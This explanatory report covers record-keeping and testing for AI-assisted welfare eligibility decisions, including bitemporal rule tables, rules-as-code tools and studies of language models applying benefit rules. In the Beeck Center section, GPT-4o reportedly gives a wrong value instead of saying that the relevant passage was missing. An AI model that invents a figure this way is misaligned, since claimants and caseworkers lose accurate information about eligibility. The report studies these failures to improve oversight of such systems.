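A query against this table needs two dates, the day whose rule matters and the day as of which to read the database. To find out what the software applied, staff enter 10 October for both. Rows B and C did not exist yet, so the query returns row A. The woman's income of $1,730 is above that row's $1,700 limit, so the result is a denial. To find out what the law was, staff enter 10 October as the day whose rule matters and today's date as the reading date. Row A has closed and row B ended on 1 October, so the query returns row C. Her income is below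 that row's $1,760 limit, so she was eligible. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) describes a legal database whose look-up function takes the same two dates, named "at" and "observerTime".

*post-graph-rag* (2026), which describes a similar database, treats the query about what the system held at the time as the one that matters for audits, because it reconstructs the answer the system gave rather than what was true then. An appeal needs both the limit the software held and the limit in law. The software's limit explains why the agency denied the woman, but the hearing official has to decide whether she qualified, which depends on the legal limit.

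A database with only one date goes wrong in one of two ways. If a programmer overwrites $1,700 with $1,760, the file later shows a denial at $1,730 under a limit of $1,760, which looks like a caseworker's careless mistake. If the database stamps the new limit with the day of the update, a search for the limit on 10 October returns $1,700 and the denial looks correct. The second error is worse because nobody has a reason to investigate. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a review of how AI search tools handle law, reports that using one date stamp for both official registration and legal effect is common.

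### Finding everyone else

The woman may appeal, but most people in her position probably won't. Because both dates are stored, the agency can look for the affected cases itself. It selects every decision the software made using row A that covers a period from 1 October 2026 onwards. It recalculates each one with row C and lists the cases where the result changes.

For single people denied for excess income, this will find those whose income was more than $1,700 and no more than $1,760. Recalculating everything is safer than searching for that range, because limits differ by household size and deductions may have changed on the same day. Some households may have been approved for too little.

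The list contains cases to reopen, and some people on it may still not qualify. If the software stopped at the income test, nobody has checked whether the woman met the other conditions. The query also misses anyone who never applied because an online screening tool, using the old limit, showed them as ineligible.

Choosing which date's rule to apply can be difficult. *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms* (2025) distinguishes the date a rule enters the legal order from the facts it may govern. For example, a tax statute can be in force in October but apply only to taxable events from January. The right version generally depends on when the relevant events happened, as *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains, though newer rules sometimes apply to earlier events. If the woman had applied on 25 September, a programme that pays from the day of application might need the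 old limit for September and the new one for October. Policy lawyers should decide this once for each rule and record it, so that caseworkers and language models don't have to work it out case by case.

Courts can also change rules retroactively. In September 2026, a federal judge moved the start of SNAP's grace period, which changed the period that had applied to earlier months. In a bitemporal table, such an order adds a row with a legal date earlier than its entry date and leaves the old rows unchanged. An official can then still see which rule the agency was following in good faith before the order.

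There is some evidence on how much the dating of rules matters, though it comes from company law. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, wrote a program for the Korean rules on which firms count as small or medium-sized, and compared its results with what 1,677 listed companies stated in their annual reports for 2015 to 2023. Applying the 2025 revenue ceilings to earlier years changed only 3.5% of the size decisions. A transitional clause outside the main text of the law mattered more. It let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018, and adding it to the program raised agreement with the reports for 2015 to 2017 from 83–86% to 89–90%.

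Benefit laws often protect current recipients temporarily in the same way. An agency that carefully dates its amounts but omits the protective clause will cut people off too early. The relative importance of amounts and such clauses differs between fields. In Bae's comparison case on US income tax, where the amounts change every year, using the previous year's law changed the tax by 1% or more on half of the test returns.

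### What a decision record contains

A decision record is everything the agency stores about one decision. Each field answers a question that may come up at a hearing, in court or during an internal check. The last column shows the entries for the invented case, in which a language model reads the pay stubs and a rule engine applies the limit.

| Field | Question it answers | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
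| Facts and their sources | What did the agency think was true, and on what evidence? | Income of $1,730, from two September pay stubs |
| Policy version | Which rules did the software apply? | The version in the software on 10 October, with the $1,700 limit |
| Legal citation | Which law does the agency rely on? | The section that sets the income limit |
| Software and model version | Which programs produced the result? | Rule engine release and exact model name |
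| Prompt and settings | What did the model have in front of it? | Instruction text, scanned pages, model settings |
| Output | What came out before anyone changed it? | Model read $1,780; rule engine returned "deny" |
| Human actions | Who changed or confirmed what, when and why? | Caseworker corrected $1,780 to $1,730, and the rule engine again returned "deny" |
| Notice sent | What did the household learn, and when? | Copy of the letter of 10 October |

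French law already gives people a right to some of the information needed to rebuild a decision. According to the lecture slides *Cadre légal et éthique des algorithmes* (2017), a public body must, on request, tell a person how far an algorithm contributed to a decision about them. It must also disclose the data and their sources, the parameters and any weights as applied to their case, and the operations the software carried out. The duty covers rule-based software as well as AI. The list does not include the software version, which an agency needs to repeat the calculation.

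The record should keep the model's original output, even after someone corrects it. Without the original $1,780, the agency could not tell whether a wrong figure came from the model or from the caseworker's typing, or find other files in which the same model had misread a three as an eight.

The screen limits what a caseworker can record. Talbert (2026) writes in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that the mandatory digital systems of US federal agencies influence what enters the administrative record that courts rely on. If a benefits screen offers only a "confirm" button, a caseworker's doubts about a pay stub will probably go unrecorded, and a judge who later reviews the file won't see them. The form needs a field where caseworkers can disagree and give a reason.

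Contracts can also obstruct reconstruction. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an eligibility product that never overwrites a rule and links each new version to the one it replaced, as reconstruction requires, but it offers further detail of the architecture only under a non-disclosure agreement. An agency buying such a product should make sure it can show the rules, and how the product applied them, at a fair hearing.

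An agency can keep policy versions permanently because they contain no personal information and take up almost no space. For personal records, the minimum periods in SNAP's regulations and the AI Act are only a starting point. It makes sense to keep these records for as long as anyone, including the agency, can reopen the decision. If an agency can demand repayment after five years, it should have to keep the evidence for five years or give up the claim.

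Privacy is a reason to keep less personal data. A bank statement that a model reads for one salary payment may also show pharmacy bills and donations to a church. The agency can store the statement once, restrict and log access to it, and link to it from each record instead of copying it into every log. Never deleting anything is suitable for rules but not for people's finances. When the retention period ends, the agency can delete the personal facts and keep only an income band, the outcome and the policy version. It could still count how many households an old error affected, although in a small county even those fields might identify someone.

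### Rules as code and the reasons in a notice

Rules as code means writing legal rules as runnable software, with each part linked to its legal source. The Digital Government Hub says the aim for US benefits is to let people review the law, a plain-language version of the logic, and the code side by side.

OpenFisca is open-source software for tax and benefit rules. Its documentation page *Legislation evolutions* uses a made-up salary tax of 20% from 2015, 25% from 2016 and 30% from 2017. Each rate has a start date and a link to the legal text, so a calculation for April 2016 uses 25%. A calculation for 2022 still uses 30%, because the last rate applies until someone enters another. When the law changes the method and not just the rate, programmers add a new formula with its own start date and leave the old one in place.

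That carry-forward caused the error in the invented October example. The software found no newer limit and used $1,700 without warning. An agency could put an expiry date on every amount that normally changes each year, so that the software alerts staff on 1 October if nobody has confirmed the new figure. OpenFisca's start dates also show only when rules took legal effect. To find out what the software applied on 10 October, the agency must keep every release it used and a log of when it installed each one.

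Catala, a programming language developed by French researchers, keeps legal text and code in one document. Its tutorial *Going modular with lists* shows an article that originally set a tax rate of 20% and a new version that sets 21% for dates from 1 January 2000. Both versions stay in the document, each above its own code, and the date of the case determines which code runs. Later articles are written as exceptions to earlier ones, as they are in the law. For example, one sets a 15% rate for parents of two or more children, and a lawyer who doubts that rate can find the sentence it came from.

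These tools can also produce a trace, a list of the steps and values in a calculation. A changelog on PyUp, a site that tracks software packages, includes an OpenFisca trace for an income tax of 150 in January 2017, which gives the rate used, 0.15, with its date. A Catala add-on turns a trace and the user's answers into a Word document that explains the result and links back to the source code.

A notice can take its reasons from the trace. In the invented case, it might read: "We denied your application because your monthly income is $1,730, based on your September pay stubs. The limit is $1,700. This limit applies from 1 October 2025." The household may not realize that the limit is a year old, but an experienced legal aid worker would.

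PolicyEngine, a non-profit's calculator for US and UK taxes and benefits, uses a language model for this last step. The software calculates one household's benefits at a single point in time, using amounts that carry dates and references. According to Society in Silico, an online book about the project, the software then passes every intermediate step to Anthropic's model Claude, which writes the explanation but does no calculating. A family might learn that it qualifies for the nutrition programme WIC because it has a child under five and an income below 185% of the poverty level. The Digital Government Hub calls the results promising but gives no figures.

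Encoded rules can also be used to check letters written by people. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) takes disputed decisions in California's version of SNAP, extracts the agency's explanation and the facts from the hearing record, and checks the explanation against encoded state rules.

Writing the code takes a lot of work, and language models can do part of it. In 2024, researchers at Georgetown University had models turn SNAP and Medicaid policy into code. The Beeck Center's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports that the models were useful, but policies with complex logic still needed outside knowledge and human oversight. Current models are much stronger, but a reviewer still needs to see where each rule came from. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to provide this, by having the model attach the document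 name, citation and a passage identifier to every rule it drafts.

### Why rerunning a model is not reconstruction

An agency that has kept the facts, the policy version and the rule engine's release can rerun a calculation and get the same answer. It can't do this reliably with a language model, because the same model may answer differently on a second run, and the vendor may update it without notice or withdraw it. If a rerun in March extracts $1,730 from the pay stub, that does not show what figure the model extracted in October. The agency therefore has to store the model's output when it makes the decision, along with the text from which the model took the figure.

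A benefits tool should record everything the model could open, such as manual pages, earlier case notes and database results, as well as the prompt. Bae had to discard a first round of tests because the model ran in a folder that held the project's files, and the names of evaluation files appeared in 33 of 78 logs. In that round, the model named the correct revenue ceiling every time without any legal text in its prompt. In an isolated folder, it was correct on 60% of the same cases. A record containing only the prompt would have shown no difference between the two rounds.

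The applicant's wording can also affect a model's decision, so an agency should keep the original text rather than a summary of it. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) studies how arbitrary models' decisions become when researchers reword the same complaint.

An agency that ran an open-weight model on its own computers could keep the exact model, which would remove the risk of silent updates and withdrawals but not all variation in the answers. Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026) ran four such models in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* and reported the software release, the context length and the setting that makes answers least random. They left other options, including whether the model reasons before answering, at their defaults. Defaults can change with the next release, so an agency should record them too.

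### Letting the model read and the rules decide

In most designs that deal with this, the model only extracts facts from documents, and explicit rules then decide. In the simplest version, used in the invented case, a caseworker confirms each fact before a rule engine applies the limit.

Hölter and colleagues built a stricter version for checking medical bills against the doctor's notes. Ordinary code first looks for the fee schedule for the date of treatment. If it does not find exactly one, the software stops without calling the model. The code then checks quantities and forbidden combinations. The model judges only whether the notes support each item on the bill, contradict it or leave out something necessary. It must quote the notes word for word when it finds support or a contradiction. If the quotation is missing or not in the notes, the software rejects the verdict but keeps a record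 of it.

The test used 36 invented cases, including one on the last day of an old fee schedule and one on the first day of the next. Compared with giving the model everything at once, the design got more cases right with two of the four models and fewer with the other two. One model went from 35 correct to 28. The quotation rule discarded 21 verdicts, 19 of which had been right. The check is also shallow, because a single matching letter counts as a quotation.

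The staged design made it easier to see what had happened. In one case, a model working alone identified an item with no applicable rule but still approved the whole bill. The staged design recorded the missing rule and returned no decision.

A benefits agency could borrow most of this, but not the default of withholding approval. That default is cautious for a doubtful medical bill, since the patient has already had the treatment, but withholding food aid can leave a family without food. When the software can't complete a benefits case, it should escalate the case to an official with the authority, time and information to change the outcome. Payments to people already receiving benefits should continue in the meantime.

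*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes a different arrangement, the Glassbox Framework, and illustrates it with benefit eligibility. A language model extracts the facts, but a Bayesian network, a diagram of conditions linked by probabilities, draws the conclusion. Experts and legal authorities specify the network beforehand. In the example, the model reads an applicant's file and finds that he is unemployed, but also finds weak signs of regular income. The network flags the conflict and sends the model back to the bank statements. The model finds no income on the second reading, and the network gives a probability of 0.87 that he is eligible. He could then challenge a specific step, such as his contribution record.

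The consistency check is a good idea, but the probabilities are harder to defend because the law generally requires an official to find that a condition is met or not met. An agency can't send someone a notice that he is 87% eligible, so somebody would have to choose a cut-off, as with the risk scores in Nevada.

The network also adjusts its estimate for each person according to what is expected of similar people. Suppose, in another invented case, that 5% of unemployed applicants and 95% of employed ones have regular income, and that a bank statement multiplies the odds of regular income by four. For an unemployed man, the odds rise from 5:95 to 20:95, or a probability of about 17%. For an employed man, the same statement gives about 99%. Leonelli wants this effect because it dampens the model's mistakes, but the network will also tend to discount evidence from people in unusual situations,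 such as an employee whose boss has stopped paying him. A rule engine can run the same consistency check with a fixed rule that sends any file showing both unemployment and income to a caseworker.

Leonelli does not claim to have built the system, and describes translating ordinary language into the network's variables as an unsolved problem. He also warns against learning the network from past decisions, because a model of what officials usually did may differ from the statute in the cases that matter.

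### Discretion, interpretation and wrong traces

Australian commentators cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) think that only rules with exact conditions are easy to encode, and that a person has to decide wherever the law calls for judgement. Datla and colleagues' results are consistent with this view. Their pipeline marked 86% of the rules it drew from the US health privacy regulation as testable, but only 33% of those from the AI Act articles on high-risk systems. In benefits, "income below $1,760" is easy to encode, while "medically frail" and "reasonable efforts" are not.

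Dating the text does not solve this, because officials can change how they apply the same standard. In another of Bae's comparison cases, German insurers decide whether hospitals may perform certain procedures, and the test for overriding a hospital's case is whether there are "justified substantial doubts". Among hospital sites below the required volume, the share still entitled to perform the procedures rose from 34% to 64% over four years of decisions. An agency needs to version its internal instructions and examples along with the law, or it will be unable to explain why two similar people got different answers a year apart.

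The Catala developers object when an agency encodes only the simple situations that cover most users and leaves the rest to people. They think this confuses claimants and caseworkers and widens the digital divide, and they want the code to cover every situation in the law. They have a point about arithmetic rules, where an agency may leave out rare households just to save money. But judgements about illness or effort have no complete set of situations to encode, so a properly staffed route to an official is better than a bad approximation.

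Even definite rules need interpreting. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) recounts an experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act. None of their rules matched exactly, and only about 3% matched in meaning. These figures somewhat overstate the practical problem, since programs that look different can still give the same results, but other work shows that outcomes do differ. Bae found that one sentence of the Korean transitional clause has two plausible readings, which give different answers in 189 of the company reports. The companies followed one reading in 130 reports and the other in 59, and Bae found no court decision or official guidance on the point.

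France's housing benefit shows how much can depend on such choices. About 5.5 million people receive it, at a cost of roughly €18 billion a year, according to Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022) in *Règles, calcul et politique*. They had no access to the official source code, so they wrote their own version and interviewed the officials who draft the law. *Rules, Computation and Politics* sorts developers' unnoticed choices into imprecision, simplification and making parts of the law invisible. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, trace similar discrepancies between the law and the software that Poland used to profile job-seekers.

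COHUBICOL, a research project on computation and law, points out in its review of Catala that programmers do not have the authority to settle what a law means, and that keeping the code in line with new court rulings may be expensive. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024) argues that the organisation using the software should be responsible for the choices in it. In practice, a named policy official should sign off each doubtful reading, and the policy version should include the alternatives the official rejected so that a claimant's lawyer can argue for one of them.

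A trace can also be complete and still wrong. In an example from Catala's tutorial, each adult owes a household tax of $10,000 and may deduct the income tax they paid, but only from their own share. Suppose one of two adults paid $12,000 in income tax and the other paid $4,000. The first owes nothing and the second owes $6,000. A program that totaled the shares and deductions first would subtract $16,000 from $20,000 and charge $4,000. Its trace would show every figure correctly, but the result would be $2,000 too low. Only someone who compared the steps with the article of law would catch the error.

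Missing facts are even harder to spot. Bae's final program disagreed with the companies' reports in 11% of cases. In a sample of 60 of these, about a third pointed to ownership rules that the program left out, and about a quarter to events before the data began. Similarly, a benefits trace could correctly apply the limit to a pay stub from a job the applicant has since lost. Leonelli warns that a well-structured but wrong trace may carry more authority than a bare answer from a model. A hearing official should therefore treat the trace as the agency's account of its decision, which the claimant can contradict with evidence.

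This reasoning is about design, and much of it rests on hypothetical cases, makers' documentation and small tests outside benefits. It can establish that the October denial would be traceable if the agency had stored both dates, but not whether busy agencies would keep the records properly, what that would cost, or whether they would reopen the cases they found. In Australia's job-seeker compliance system, the software stayed the same after the law changed, and storing a second date helps only if someone enters the change. Hölter and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether their records help human reviewers. An agency could test its own records fairly cheaply by choosing 50 old denials at random and asking staff who weren't involved in them to rebuild each decision.

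## Tests of language models on eligibility rules and explanations

Using a rule engine to make the decision is worth the extra work only if language models make mistakes when they apply the rules themselves. Researchers have tested how well models apply rules, write rules as code, check the reasons in notices and answer claimants' questions. Most of the tests are small, and all used models older than the best ones available in December 2026.

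### Applying rules with nested exceptions

Many benefit rules have exceptions, and some of those exceptions have exceptions. In *Confidently Wrong*, three people from the software company Aethis tested how well language models handle these nested exceptions. They gave a model the text of a rule and a list of facts about an applicant, and asked whether the applicant qualified. They tested eight models, but not every model on every rule.

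Of the 225 scenarios, 99 are in two sets that use real requirements for British citizenship. The other two sets use rules that the team made up: a law on certifying spacecraft crews (68 scenarios) and a construction insurance policy modelled on real ones (58). None of the four sets concerns a welfare benefit. Aethis also makes a rule engine for eligibility decisions, so it gains when language models do badly. Its engine scored 225 out of 225, but this means little because the answer key was the same set of encoded rules that the engine runs.

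The spacecraft law requires 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, except on orbital missions, and anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt whatever their age or mission. An applicant therefore passes if any one of these is true:

- they have 500 hours and a licence
- they are 60 or over and the mission is not orbital
- they have 1,000 hours or more

A 59-year-old pilot with exactly 1,000 hours and no licence is too young for the age exemption, but her hours are enough on their own. A rule engine tests each condition separately, so failing the licence and age conditions does not affect the hours condition. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected her in all three runs. They seem to have treated the exemption for experienced pilots as if it depended on age. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted her every time.

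In March 2026, Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right, and all seven errors were wrongful rejections. The team ran each of those seven scenarios ten times, and all 70 answers were wrong. If the model had a 5% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, it would get all 70 wrong less than 3% of the time. Asking the model several times and taking the majority answer, a common safeguard, would not have helped these applicants.

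On the simpler citizenship rules, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 made no errors. GPT-5-nano, a much cheaper model, got only 21 of the 43 English-language scenarios right and classified 22 eligible people as ineligible. An agency that picks a model by price can therefore get serious errors even with fairly simple rules.

The team then tried to fix Opus 4.6's errors with a new prompt that told it to evaluate each exemption separately and warned it about exceptions to exceptions. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now approved 20 people who did not qualify, including some with 499 flight hours and some with expired medical certificates. Accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. Although the prompt described the original mistake correctly, it led the model to apply exemptions too generously. Staff who retested only the seven failed scenarios would probably have seen an improvement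 and put the prompt into use.

This was only one prompt, and the team planned to try three other approaches, such as giving the model worked examples or having it criticise its own answer, but had not done so by July 2026. The result is good evidence that agencies should rerun every test after changing a prompt, but weaker evidence that prompts cannot solve the problem.

### Accuracy that changes under the same name

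In April 2026 the team repeated some of the tests with the same prompt and model names. Opus 4.6 now got 67 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right, while Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 correct to 60. GPT-5.4, which had got 56 of 58 insurance policy scenarios right in March, made no errors on those or on 16 new ones. Neither company had announced a new version under these names. The team could not retest GPT-5.3 because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

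The GPT-5.4 result is weak evidence of a change because it depends on two answers. The Opus 4.6 result is much stronger evidence. The model failed the same seven scenarios on every run in March, so luck can hardly explain why it made only one error in April.

The testing software is another possible cause. The team used a separate script for the April runs, and it had already corrected two results that were caused, or probably caused, by faults in its test set-up. In one case, the software had counted replies that were cut off early as wrong answers, which made GPT-5.3 look far worse than it was. Whichever explanation is right, a test from March may not describe the system an agency is running in April, and the agency may be unable to find out why.

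A model's settings can also affect its accuracy. For April the team wrote 20 harder insurance scenarios, on which GPT-5.4 made one error with its default settings and none with reasoning effort set to "low". By default the model answered every question immediately, while the "low" setting made it work through each one first. On the same scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 made one error and the newer Opus 4.7 made two.

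Three of the four set-ups got the same scenario wrong, approving a claim that the policy excludes. An agency therefore can't assume that a model's errors will always go in the same direction. Opus 4.7's other error was on a project worth £499 million, just under a £500 million threshold. Income limits are also thresholds, and many benefit applicants are close to one.

### Turning manuals into rules and code

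In March 2025, Georgetown's Beeck Center published four experiments that covered seven states. One was an attempt to turn SNAP and Medicaid policy into code. The models were GPT-4o and two chatbots from 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but some of the reasons for the failures still apply.

In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o each state's policy manual and asked it 19 questions per programme, such as who is eligible. Two people scored the 228 answers from 1 to 5. Accuracy averaged above 4 in every state, but completeness was much lower, and none of the answers on Michigan's SNAP manual scored 4 or 5 for completeness. When asked who could get SNAP in Georgia, the model listed being aged 53 to 59 and enrolling voluntarily in a work programme. It had apparently found a passage on work requirements and presented it as the general rule. A reader who didn't know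 SNAP might have believed this answer, since the details came from the official manual.

In another experiment, the researchers wrote a template of rules with blanks for the values and had GPT-4o fill it in for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Without policy documents, the model got none of the income and asset limits right, but it did well on rules that are the same nationwide, such as most citizenship rules. When the software also searched the state manuals and gave the model the relevant passages, nearly every value was correct. One of the few errors was in how long Georgia approves a household. The passage with the answer was missing from the document collection, and the model gave a wrong value instead of reporting that it had found none.

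In the last experiment, GPT-4o wrote programs to determine whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia must register for work. With a short prompt, the program crashed because it relied on a fact it had never asked the user for. A detailed prompt gave the best result, but that program was only partly correct and had age limits written into the code, where someone updating it after a policy change could easily miss them.

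The researchers also had the model summarise the policy, turn the summary into an outline, and turn the outline into code, and errors carried over from each step to the next. The summary left out the exemption for people aged 51 to 59 who are medically unfit or care for a child under six. The outline exempted carers regardless of whom they cared for, and the final program did not run.

The two raters were not experts in state policy, and the coding test covered one rule in one state. Today's models probably won't produce crashes like these, but problems are still likely when the right passage is missing. A better model may be more likely to report the gap, but it cannot supply a state's current figure if neither its training data nor the document collection contains it.

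*Confidently Wrong* includes a newer test of model-written rules, using questions that other researchers wrote for LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks. For nine of the tasks, a model turned the official task description into rules, and the team checked the rules on a handful of test cases. A model then read the facts of each case, and the rule engine decided it. This combination got 900 of 949 cases right (94.8%).

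It did best on tasks with several separate conditions. On the US rule about hearsay evidence, it got 45 of 47 cases right, while the three models working alone got between 35 and 40. On six tasks chosen at random, most of which asked about a single condition, it clearly outperformed only GPT-5.4, and much of that lead came from the prompt. On one contract task, GPT-5.4 got 83 of 154 cases right with LegalBench's standard prompt, which includes worked examples, and 143 with the examples removed. Benchmark scores depend on both the model and the prompt, so an agency has to test the exact combination it plans to use.

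The LegalBench result gives some support to designs in which a model reads the documents and explicit rules determine the outcome. The engine applied its rules consistently, but about one case in 20 still came out wrong, nearly always on tasks where the answer depended mostly on how the model had read a text.

### Checking a notice against the regulation

In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) checked explanations from CalFresh, California's SNAP programme, against encoded rules. Their system uses a logic solver, a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true at once. The method applies whether a person, a rule engine or a model made the original decision.

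One of their cases concerns a man in San Diego who lived alone, worked part-time at Target and received unemployment benefits. In June 2020 the county told him that his CalFresh would stop because his income was too high. The check works as follows:

1. A language model translates the regulation into a logical rule: if gross income is above the limit for the household's size, the household is not eligible. The system stores the rule with its section number.
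2. The model translates the reason in the notice into the same form.
3. Software takes the facts from the record of the man's appeal: one person, $728.11 a month in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, which makes $2,678.41, and a limit of $2,082.
4. The solver compares the rule, the reason, the facts and the outcome "not eligible". Because $2,678.41 is more than $2,082, the rule requires "not eligible", which matches the outcome. The notice passes.
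5. The researchers change the outcome to "eligible" and leave everything else as it was. The rule still requires "not eligible", so the statements can no longer all be true. The solver reports a contradiction and returns a small group of conflicting statements, including the section number of the regulation.

The researchers tested the solver on 50 cases from California's public register of hearing decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. They ran each case once as written and once with the outcome reversed. The solver gave the expected answer in 97.7% of the checks, and all the errors were in the student cases.

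It was less good at finding the right provision. Its F1 scores, which fall when it misses the right provision or names extra ones, ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. A solver that always names the right provision and two others scores 0.5, so a reviewer checking income might typically have to read about three provisions to find the relevant one. That is a useful short list for a lawyer, but it is not precise enough to paste into a notice.

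One of the encoded rules may explain some of the errors in student cases. CalFresh requires students to meet an exemption to be eligible. The model encoded this as "if the applicant is a student, the applicant has an exemption", with no mention of eligibility. This rule doesn't allow for a student without an exemption, when it should treat that student as ineligible. The solver would then find a contradiction when such a student is correctly denied. The rule looks plausible at a glance, and a reviewer would probably notice the mistake only by running a test case through it.

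The larger weakness is that the researchers made all the faulty examples themselves by reversing outcomes. A county is unlikely to send a letter that approves someone because their income is too high. Real notices go wrong in less obvious ways that the study did not test, such as using an old limit, counting income the person no longer receives or citing the wrong rule.

Some of them might well get through. Suppose a county denies a woman with an income of $1,500 and tells her that she is over the $2,082 limit. The rule in the San Diego example applies only to people above the limit, so "not eligible" doesn't contradict it, and the notice passes. To catch the error, the system would also have to encode the notice's claim that her income is above the limit, so that the solver could compare $1,500 with $2,082 and find the contradiction. This would be easy to add, but testing the system by reversing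 the outcome of a correct denial would never reveal that this check was missing.

A more realistic test could use the same register, which includes the outcome of each appeal. Researchers could select notices that hearing officials found faulty and count how many the solver flags. However, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla stress that a failed check shows only that the explanation does not justify the decision. The household may still be ineligible for a reason the letter left out.

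### Three qualities of an explanation

An explanation of a decision needs separate tests for whether it is easy to read, whether it is legally sufficient, and whether it gives the agency's actual reasons, because it can have one of these qualities without the others.

| Quality | How to test it | What it would take in the San Diego case |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to read | Ask recipients what the letter means and what they can do next | "Your income is too high for CalFresh" |
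| Legally sufficient | Compare the letter with the notice rules and the regulation it relies on | The income limit for one person, the section that sets it, and the right to a hearing |
| Reports the actual reasons | Compare the letter with the decision record | Wages of $728.11 plus unemployment benefits of $1,950.30, set against the limit the county used |

In the San Diego case, the reason passed the solver's check but did not answer the man's question. As quoted in the study, the reason gave no amounts, and the solver's figures came from the appeal record. At the hearing, he agreed that he had received both payments but testified that someone had told him unemployment benefits would not count. A letter listing the two amounts would have shown him what the disagreement was about before he appealed.

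The limit shows how an explanation can be sufficient without being accurate. The county calculated a maximum of $1,354. The solver's check used $2,082, a higher limit set at twice the poverty level for households that qualify through a different route. His income was above both, so the difference did not affect him. It would matter to someone with an income of $1,700, which falls between the two limits. A letter to that person would need to state which limit the county applied and why they could not qualify through the other route.

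Readable explanations can also lead people to trust an assistant without evidence that it is reliable. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people who had been denied SNAP benefits at least once. Participants read a simulated rejection letter and questioned a GPT-4o assistant that could draw on a state policy manual. Some expected to speak more freely to software because they feared a caseworker might judge them. Participants often chose between AI and caseworkers without clear evidence about how either performed, and the researchers recommend that agencies publish such evidence. The sample was small and unusually well educated, with nine of the ten holding a bachelor's or professional degree, so the study can suggest why people trust an assistant but not how many do.

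When a language model makes the decision itself, it is especially hard to test whether its stated reasons are the actual ones, because there is no list of steps to compare them with. *Confidently Wrong* asked the models for their reasoning but scored only the verdicts, so a correct answer with a bad reason counted as correct. Staff can change one figure and run the case again, as they can with a rule engine, but with a language model this takes many runs and is only a partial test. If the model gives the man's unemployment benefits as a reason, staff can remove them and run the case 20 times. If the model still mostly answers "not eligible", the unemployment benefits were probably not the reason for the decision.

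### Advising claimants

Many people ask a chatbot about benefits before they apply. If the answer discourages them from applying, they will receive no determination or notice and will have nothing to appeal.

Ho and colleagues found chatbots on the websites of 25 states in 2025 and asked each of them three questions about unemployment insurance. Most were not advanced AI and matched questions to prepared answers. Fourteen gave a helpful answer on how to file a claim, eight on which documents to have ready, and six on whether someone who quit for health reasons could qualify. Even a relevant link counted as helpful. New York's chatbot, which had won an innovation award, answered none of the three questions. New Jersey's responded to the question about documents with a message that federal pandemic benefits had ended, which a claimant could easily take to mean that unemployment insurance had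 ended too.

Five states appeared to use generative AI, and the researchers asked their chatbots eleven harder questions. Mississippi's and Indiana's chatbots each answered ten correctly, Florida's nine, Michigan's seven and South Dakota's three. The chatbots handled questions of judgement well. When a user claimed to know for a fact that people who quit because they dislike their job still qualify, none of the chatbots agreed.

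Most of the errors involved arithmetic and dates. Florida requires total earnings of at least one and a half times the earnings in the person's best quarter. For someone whose best quarter was $3,000, the minimum is $4,500. The chatbot stated the formula correctly but concluded that $7,000 was not enough. Michigan counts earnings from the first four of the last five completed quarters. For a claim in early 2020, Michigan's chatbot listed the right five quarters, from the end of 2018 to the end of 2019, but chose the last four. Someone who had earned well in late 2018 and little in late 2019 could have concluded that applying was pointless.

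Newer models make far fewer of these errors, but a state's chatbot may run on an older or cheaper one. A safer design uses ordinary code for the sums and dates, as PolicyEngine does, and the model for the conversation. Agencies also need to repeat their tests. When Ho and colleagues first tested Indiana's chatbot in August 2024, several of its answers contradicted the state's handbook, but a year later it was one of the two best. Eleven questions are enough to identify a weak chatbot but too few to rank the good ones reliably.

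General chatbots had a different weakness in the Beeck Center's experiments, where they gave incomplete answers. ChatGPT, Gemini and GPT-4o, working without policy documents, averaged above 4 out of 5 for giving current, state-specific information on SNAP and Medicaid. Their average for completeness was about 3, and it fell to 2 when the question was who is eligible. Missing information can do as much harm as a wrong answer, because a person who qualifies only through an exemption needs to know about it.

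People who act on bad advice usually have no legal remedy. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), the Supreme Court refused to hold the government to an official's mistaken advice about benefits, and Ho and colleagues expect courts to treat chatbots the same way. Chatbot errors also don't appear in a state's payment error rate, so an agency will learn of them only by testing the chatbot.

### From a test score to a caseload

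A model with a perfect test score could still make many errors in practice. GPT-5.4 got all 74 insurance scenarios right in April, but a model that makes mistakes 4% of the time would have about a one in 20 chance of getting the same score. In an agency that makes 10,000 determinations a month, that error rate would mean 400 wrong decisions a month. This calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the agency's work, which they never were in these studies.

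An agency should also report accuracy separately for each kind of case, because a model can have high overall accuracy and still often get one kind wrong. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 cases depend on a nested exception, and that a model gets 10% of those wrong and 0.1% of the rest. It will make about 30 errors in total, which is 99.7% accuracy, but one in ten of the people who needed the exception would get the wrong decision. Lawmakers often write such exceptions for people who are old, ill or caring for someone.

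Test cases are also tidier than real ones. *Confidently Wrong* gave the models complete, labelled facts, such as an age and a number of flight hours. A caseworker may have a blurred pay stub, an address that doesn't match and a form with two questions left blank. The benchmark also has an answer key, while the right decision in a live case may be in dispute until a hearing official settles it. Companies may also train later models on published scenarios, so rising scores can partly reflect memorization.

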